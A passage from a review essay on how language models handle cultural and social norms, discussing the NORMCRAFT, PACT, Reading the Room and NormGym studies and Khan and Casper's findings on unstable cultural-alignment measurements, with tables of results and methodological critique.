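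NORMCRAFT's generator often misses part of the norm. The judge also rated the generated norms directly, and their average on SafeWorld was equivalent to 2.3 out of 4. A 2 means a norm is partly right but misses or changes something important, and a 3 means it has only minor faults. The generator does much worse on norms from elsewhere than on new norms prepared in the same way as its training data, which averaged 3.3.

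Some errors may begin in the training data. In one example, a visitor to a home in Israel sees a pile of shoes by the door and hesitates. The target output is the norm that removing one's shoes before entering a home in Israel is considered respectful. Many Israeli households don't expect this, and the pile would be a good reason for a visitor to remove their shoes in any country. A generator trained on this example may produce the same norm for a home with no shoes at the door. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote and reviewed the training examples, but it checked them against the source norm, so the review would not catch an error in that norm.

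The experiments don't measure how often the responder repeats a false norm. Researchers could test this by replacing correct norms with false ones and counting how many appear in the answers. They could also give the responder the exact reference norm to see how many of the remaining failures come from the generator and how many from the responder.

Because the norm is written out, a developer can inspect it before the responder uses it, which is impossible when the norm exists only in a model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting users challenge a generated norm or decline advice based on it. Users would have to see the norm to do either, but the responder's instructions for SafeWorld forbid mentioning the hidden set-up.

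## Disagreement within a culture and norms that no bank holds

Scoring an answer against a reference norm, as the NORMCRAFT evaluation does, assumes that a culture has one answer and that somebody has recorded it. It is doubtful that a culture has one answer, since raters disputed many of NormBank's labels and CALI's American and Indian workers agreed only moderately within their own groups. The rules of an office, family or online forum may also exist only in its members' habits, in which case nobody has recorded them.

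### A preference that conflicts with a norm

Suppose a guest arrives at a home in Afghanistan, where hosts expect visitors to take off their shoes and wait to be seated. The guest is staying only briefly and would rather keep his shoes on. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a dataset of such conflicts called PACT, short for Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off. Each item contains:

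- an actor, who has to decide what to do (the guest)
- a receiver, whose country determines the local norm (the host)
- the norm itself
- a preference that conflicts with it
- the age and gender of both people, and the actor's country, which is the same as the receiver's, a nearby one or a distant one

PACT takes its norms from NormAd and CultureAtlas and uses preferences written by GPT-4o. The tested model is given the norm and chooses between following the culture and allowing the preference. PACT therefore tests how much weight a model gives a norm, not whether it has learned the norm.

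The items come in three configurations, shown here with the shoes.

| Configuration | The guest | The host |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Wants to keep his shoes on | Wants the custom followed |
| C2 | Wants to follow the custom | Would rather he kept them on |
| C3 | Wants to keep his shoes on | Would rather he kept them on |

The custom allows exceptions, and the host's wishes probably justify one because guests follow it largely out of respect for the host. In C1, the guest's only reason to break the custom is his own convenience. In C3, he offends nobody by keeping his shoes on, unless others in the house object. C2 is harder to interpret because the prompt asks whether the actor should follow the cultural expectation or "their personal preference", and this guest prefers to follow the custom. The two options therefore mean the same thing unless the model takes "their" to refer to the host.

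### How often models allow the preference

Borah and colleagues tested six models, five of them small open ones. The table shows how often each allowed the preference, in percent.

| Model | CultureAtlas items | NormAd items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 23.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | 8.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 3.2 | 20.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 0.6 |

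By these figures, all six models followed the norm more often than not. Llama and GPT did so less often, and the paper describes them as favouring personal preferences and Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral as favouring norms. The exact rates are uncertain. The two identical figures for GPT may be a copying error, and the paper does not explain why Llama's result differed in a separate experiment, where it allowed 74 percent of preferences. DeepSeek and OLMo swap places between the two sources, so the ranking depends partly on how the source describes a norm.

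Agreement between the two people made a large difference for Llama. On NormAd items, it allowed the preference 35 percent of the time in C1, 37 percent in C2 and 75 percent in C3. The increase is reasonable, since a politeness norm matters much less when the person it protects would rather ignore it. Mistral followed the norm almost every time, even in C3.

The strength of the reason behind a preference made almost no difference to how often the preference prevailed. Across all models, preferences based on matters such as health, safety or privacy prevailed 23.5 percent of the time, and those based on minor convenience 24.4 percent, though an allergy is surely a better excuse for turning down a dish than a wish to save time. But the researchers sorted the reasons by keyword, and the stronger reasons may have conflicted with stricter norms, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models ignore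 the reason.

Instruction tuning, which trains a model that continues text to follow instructions, affected the models differently. It made Llama much more willing to allow preferences and Qwen slightly more so, while the other open models moved towards the norm, Mistral most of all. A model's deference to norms therefore doesn't come only from the text it was first trained on. Borah and colleagues note that Llama's developers describe training it on human preferences for helpfulness and safety, but don't claim that this caused the shift.

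### The effect of country, age and gender

Country shifted the models' choices by 7.8 percent, age by 1 percent and gender by 0.7 percent. Models allowed slightly more preferences for younger people and for women. With hundreds of thousands of items, even these tiny differences are statistically significant, but they matter little in practice.

The models were more permissive when the scene was set in a Western or Latin American country and stricter when it was set in South Asia, East Asia or the Middle East. Llama allowed the most preferences in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and the fewest in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. This pattern could reflect a stereotype about which societies tolerate individual choice, or it could reflect differences between the norms tested for each country. For example, an American item about how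 much to tip leaves more room for preference than an Afghan item about wearing a hijab. Testing the same norm under different country names would separate the two explanations, but PACT doesn't do this.

Changing the actor's country gives a cleaner comparison because the scene and the norm stay the same. Models treated a norm as more binding on people who had grown up with it, allowing the preference in about 12 percent of cases when the actor was a local and in up to 17 percent when the actor was a foreigner.

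### How people judged their own culture

The team also surveyed 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, using 63 scenes from NormAd. The scenes were set in the participant's own country, a nearby country or a distant one. For each scene, participants said what they would do in the actor's place and what most people there would consider appropriate.

| Setting of the scene | Would follow the norm | Say most people would find the norm appropriate | Agreement |
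|---|---|---|---|
| Own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| Nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| Distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

Agreement is the share of a group that gave the more common answer, so with two options it can't fall below 50 percent. People agreed least about their own country. They also followed its norms least often, which is the reverse of what the models predicted for locals.

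People can know a norm without intending to follow it. In one scene, a Brazilian host offers coffee late in the day to a guest who avoids caffeine at that hour. Four in five Brazilians said that most people would consider it appropriate to accept, but only one in five would accept it themselves. A bank with one label for this scene could record either the injunctive norm (accepting) or the descriptive one (declining), but not both.

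The direction of the gap varied by country. Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom (42 percent chose the preference) than they thought others would approve of (30 percent). South Africans allowed themselves less (34 and 41 percent), as did Americans (23 and 27 percent). Americans chose the preference for themselves least often, although a simple contrast between individualist and collectivist societies would predict the most freedom in the United States.

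Borah and colleagues attribute the lower agreement at home to familiarity, since people notice more variety in their own group than in others. The survey's design may also have contributed, because its instructions told participants which choice followed the local expectation. People who know nothing about Afghanistan can only rely on those instructions, so they will agree with one another. Everyone who judged the Afghan shoe scene from a distant country said they would take off their shoes. No Afghans took part, so the survey can't show whether Afghans would insist on it.

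The result is more striking for locals, who saw the expected answer and still rejected it in about three of every ten judgments of what most people would find appropriate. Even the Cultural Atlas's carefully reviewed norms can therefore be controversial within the culture they describe. However, the results for single scenes seem to come from only five or six people each, and the participants were members of the general public rather than experts on the culture. The totals also don't match, because 200 people answering two questions on each of seven scenes would give 2,800 judgments, but the paper reports 4,098.

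### What matching the majority hides

Suppose 95 percent of people would follow the norm in one scene and 55 percent in another. A model that always follows the norm matches the majority in both scenes and gets a perfect score, even though it disagrees with 5 percent of people in the first and 45 percent in the second. Since people in the survey followed the norm about three-quarters of the time, a model can match the majority in many scenes by following every norm it is shown.

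To detect this, the team measured whether models were less consistent where people were more divided. For scene i, let hᵢ be the share of people who followed the norm and mᵢ the share of the model's answers that did. The team compared

uᵢ = max(hᵢ, 1 − hᵢ) and vᵢ = max(mᵢ, 1 − mᵢ)

In the example, u is 0.95 for the first scene and 0.55 for the second. A model that always followed the norm would have a v of 1 for both, so v would not show that the second scene was contested. To get a range of answers, the researchers had each model respond to each scene as 20 different people, varying in country, age and gender.

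The highest correlation between a model's consistency and human agreement was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini, which means the model's consistency accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in human agreement. The correlation may be low partly because a split among six people is a noisy estimate of the split in the population. The paper doesn't report how well one half of the participants would predict the other half, which would show how high a model could reasonably score.

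Some mismatches are too large for noise alone to explain. In a scene on an Argentine bus, 73 percent of participants would keep their seat for comfort instead of offering it to someone else, and none of the models gave that answer. As in CALI, telling a model which country to answer for didn't reliably help. It brought OLMo and Qwen closer to the human rates and moved DeepSeek further away.

### Whether the measurement is stable

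The order of the options also affected some models. When asked what it would do itself, OLMo chose the norm 42 percent of the time when the norm was option A and 88 percent when it was option B. PACT shuffles the order so that this bias doesn't favour one side overall, but many of OLMo's individual choices still reflect the order more than the norm.

Khan and Casper measured such effects in tests of cultural alignment, the match between a model's answers and those of people in a given culture. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They varied the format by reversing the options or asking for an option's number instead of its text. The countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changing only the format often moved a model's answers further than that. A model that scores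 closer to Japan than to Nigeria could therefore score closer to Nigeria when the options are reversed.

They also tested whether a match on a few cultural dimensions predicts a match on others. They grouped countries by some of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions, which include individualism and tolerance of uncertainty, and compared the result with the grouping from all six. With only one or two dimensions, the groups matched little better than chance. This was true of both human and model answers, so it is a reason to distrust narrow tests rather than a fault in the models.

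Prompts that told models to answer as people from a particular country also worked badly. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With a software-optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.9. These ratios probably overstate the failure, because a country's answer is an average over many people, and averages tend to lie close together, whereas a model has to pick one option. One person's answers would also be some distance from every national average.

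Khan and Casper's last experiment is relevant to PACT. Earlier research had reported that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above those in others, based on questions that forced it to choose. Khan and Casper repeated the comparison for 11 countries and found that GPT-4o ranked them when it had no neutral option, but answered "no preference" every time when it had one. PACT also forces a choice, though Borah and colleagues say that either option may be reasonable. A model with no real leaning still has to pick one, and if it repeats an arbitrary choice, the choice looks like a policy. A neutral option has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a slight leaning. Running PACT both ways would show how much of each model's apparent deference to norms remains when the model doesn't have to choose.

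The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025. Khan and Casper accept that alignment may be stable in particular cases, and they recommend that researchers register their methods before running a test and have others try to overturn the result.

### Arbitrary rules that no training text contains

When a group's rules are unwritten, newcomers have to learn them by taking part. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this, using 48 arbitrary rules that could not have appeared as norms in the models' training data. One rule requires a tick symbol in every message, another requires the word "true" exactly twice, and another requires the invented word "drendal" in place of "and". Real groups also enforce arbitrary rules, such as dress codes.

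The community consists of two agents that run on GPT-5 nano and know the rule. The newcomer runs on a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, and doesn't know the rule. They debate 50 difficult exam questions, with three rounds per question. If the newcomer's message follows the rule, the others share their reasoning, which improves the newcomer's answers. If not, they reply "No response." without explaining why. The newcomer mostly watches at first, then takes part increasingly often.

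A newcomer with only a record of the last ten debates almost never followed the rule, even when the researchers used Claude Sonnet for it. They then added a separate component, which they call a normative module, to edit the newcomer's messages before it sent them. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the message to resemble the community's messages, without stating a rule.
- Infer + Edit writes down the rule it has inferred, then edits the message to follow it.
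- Theory of Mind estimates what each member believes the rule to be, and revises its own guess after each debate.
- Contrastive compares the community's messages with the newcomer's rejected ones.

Direct Edit did best, producing messages that followed the rule 61 percent of the time. The model running the module mattered about as much as the design. Gemma 4 31B averaged 69 percent across the designs, compared with 36 percent for Qwen3 8B and 35 percent for GPT-5 nano. Rules that required inserting a symbol or phrase were easiest, at 61 percent, and those that required an exact count were hardest, at 17 percent. A module could infer that "true" must appear exactly twice and still miscount, so a failure doesn't always mean that the module didn't infer the rule.

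Wynn and colleagues conclude that a model needs a dedicated component to learn norms, but their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, which is that the instructions differed. The newcomer's instructions were to find constructive ways to restart a discussion when others wouldn't engage, with no mention that the group might have a hidden rule. Every module's instructions were to match the group's patterns or find its rule. With one extra sentence to that effect, the newcomer might have done much better without a module.

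### Copying habits along with the rule

In a second experiment, individual members of the community had habits that nobody enforced. The modules copied these too, and the ones that followed the rule most often also copied the most habits. In one run, the rule was to include a lightning symbol, but the Theory of Mind module inferred that every message also needed a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish".

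Young children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for social rules, but earlier research found that they copy less when copying has a downside for them. Wynn and colleagues therefore gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules kept copying these habits and ran out of room for the rule and the answer. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

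Copying everything is a sensible strategy, though, when copying carries no penalty. A newcomer that does this also copies the real rule, so the community accepts it, and it never gets evidence that the star was unnecessary. To find out, it would have to leave out one habit at a time and risk being ignored. The version with a word limit is better evidence of a failure, because the modules knew about the limit and had a reason to experiment.

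### Learning from penalties in NormGym

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested stronger models in a setting where everyone can see the penalties. A newcomer enters a simulated place such as a café, laid out as a grid, with five to nine other agents. It has errands to run, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also enforces one of 50 hidden norms, which fall into four families:

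- Access: where an agent may go, for instance which exit it may use.
- Procedure: how or when it may move, such as walking in only one direction around the room.
- Coordination: how it must behave relative to others, such as queueing in a zigzag.
- Allocation: who gets a shared resource, such as which group may sit where.

Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red X that everyone can see. The newcomer spends 200 steps learning and writes down its current belief about the norm at each step. Its final belief is then fixed, and it has to complete new errands without breaking the norm. By design, the shortest route in these errands always breaks it. The table shows how often, in percent, each model finished its errands without a violation.

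| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best person on each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Four small open models scored between 0 and 3.3 percent. The human score covers 25 of the norms and counts only the best result on each, so an average person would score lower. It shows that people can solve the task, but it doesn't measure how much better they are than the models.

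Opus 5 completed 96 percent of its goals when violations didn't count, so the errands themselves were not the obstacle. What it learned also carried over to a new layout, where it did nearly as well (51.3 percent) as in the original.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after watching others behave correctly. Li and colleagues sometimes say that models rely only on their own violations, but their measurements show some learning from other agents' penalties. Most human participants reported relying either on watching others or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

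In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty, but the model kept its belief until it received a penalty itself. Limited memory does not seem to explain this. The set-up keeps a lasting record of violations and only the last ten steps of everything else, but at about three such moves per step, those ten steps contained about 30 counterexamples on average.

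One result conflicts with the indiscriminate copying reported in *Reading the Room*. Li and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the eight norms it had learned perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model still scored 100 percent on six of the eight, and it never mistook the habit for the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than the models in the other study, and a red X marks a violation more clearly than a missing reply does. Either difference could explain why it distinguished the habit from the norm, so indiscriminate copying may not be a general property of language models.

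Training helped only a little. The team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it both to act correctly and to judge other agents' actions raised its score from 0 to 13.7 percent (7 of 51 episodes). Its beliefs still barely changed after it watched other agents.

Both studies simplify social life. Their norms never change, and NormGym's penalties are immediate and public. In a real workplace, people may show disapproval with a glance or by not inviting someone, which would probably make norms harder to learn. But a newcomer there can ask a colleague, which neither study allows.

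### What a written norm makes possible

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its score from 44.0 to 90.7 percent, which is a strong argument for writing norms down wherever possible. An agent that learns mainly from its own violations has to offend people before it learns. This does little harm when the only result is a red X on a grid, but a care robot that learns where not to go by upsetting residents does real harm, which a written list would prevent.

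People can also challenge a written norm before anyone acts on it, as with the norms NORMCRAFT generates. Some of NormGym's norms reserve doors or seats for agents from one social group, identified by shirt colour. An agent that learned such a norm would help maintain segregated seating. If the same rule were in a norm bank, the people it excludes could find it and object, and the developer could remove it. An agent that infers rules from penalties goes through no comparable stage where people review them.

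Someone still has to find and correct a bank's errors. For PACT, four annotators checked 200 scenes and found 96 percent usable. GPT-5.4 mini then checked the rest, and the paper reports that the team removed the scenes the model flagged. But the final total of 318,720 items is exactly the 6,640 scenes from before this check multiplied by the 48 combinations of country, age and gender, so either the check removed nothing or the total predates it.

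Based on the survey, a norm bank could make better use of people's judgments by recording both what they think one should do and what they say they would do. If many Brazilians say they would decline the late coffee, the bank's entry could record the 80 percent who think one should accept it and the 20 percent who say they would. CultureBank's agreement field is a rough attempt at this.

A system can learn norms from a community and still keep a record of them. NormGym's agents and three of the four modules in *Reading the Room* already write down, in plain language, the norm they have inferred. A member of the lightning-symbol community who read the Theory of Mind module's version could have immediately crossed out the star, "side" and "velmish".
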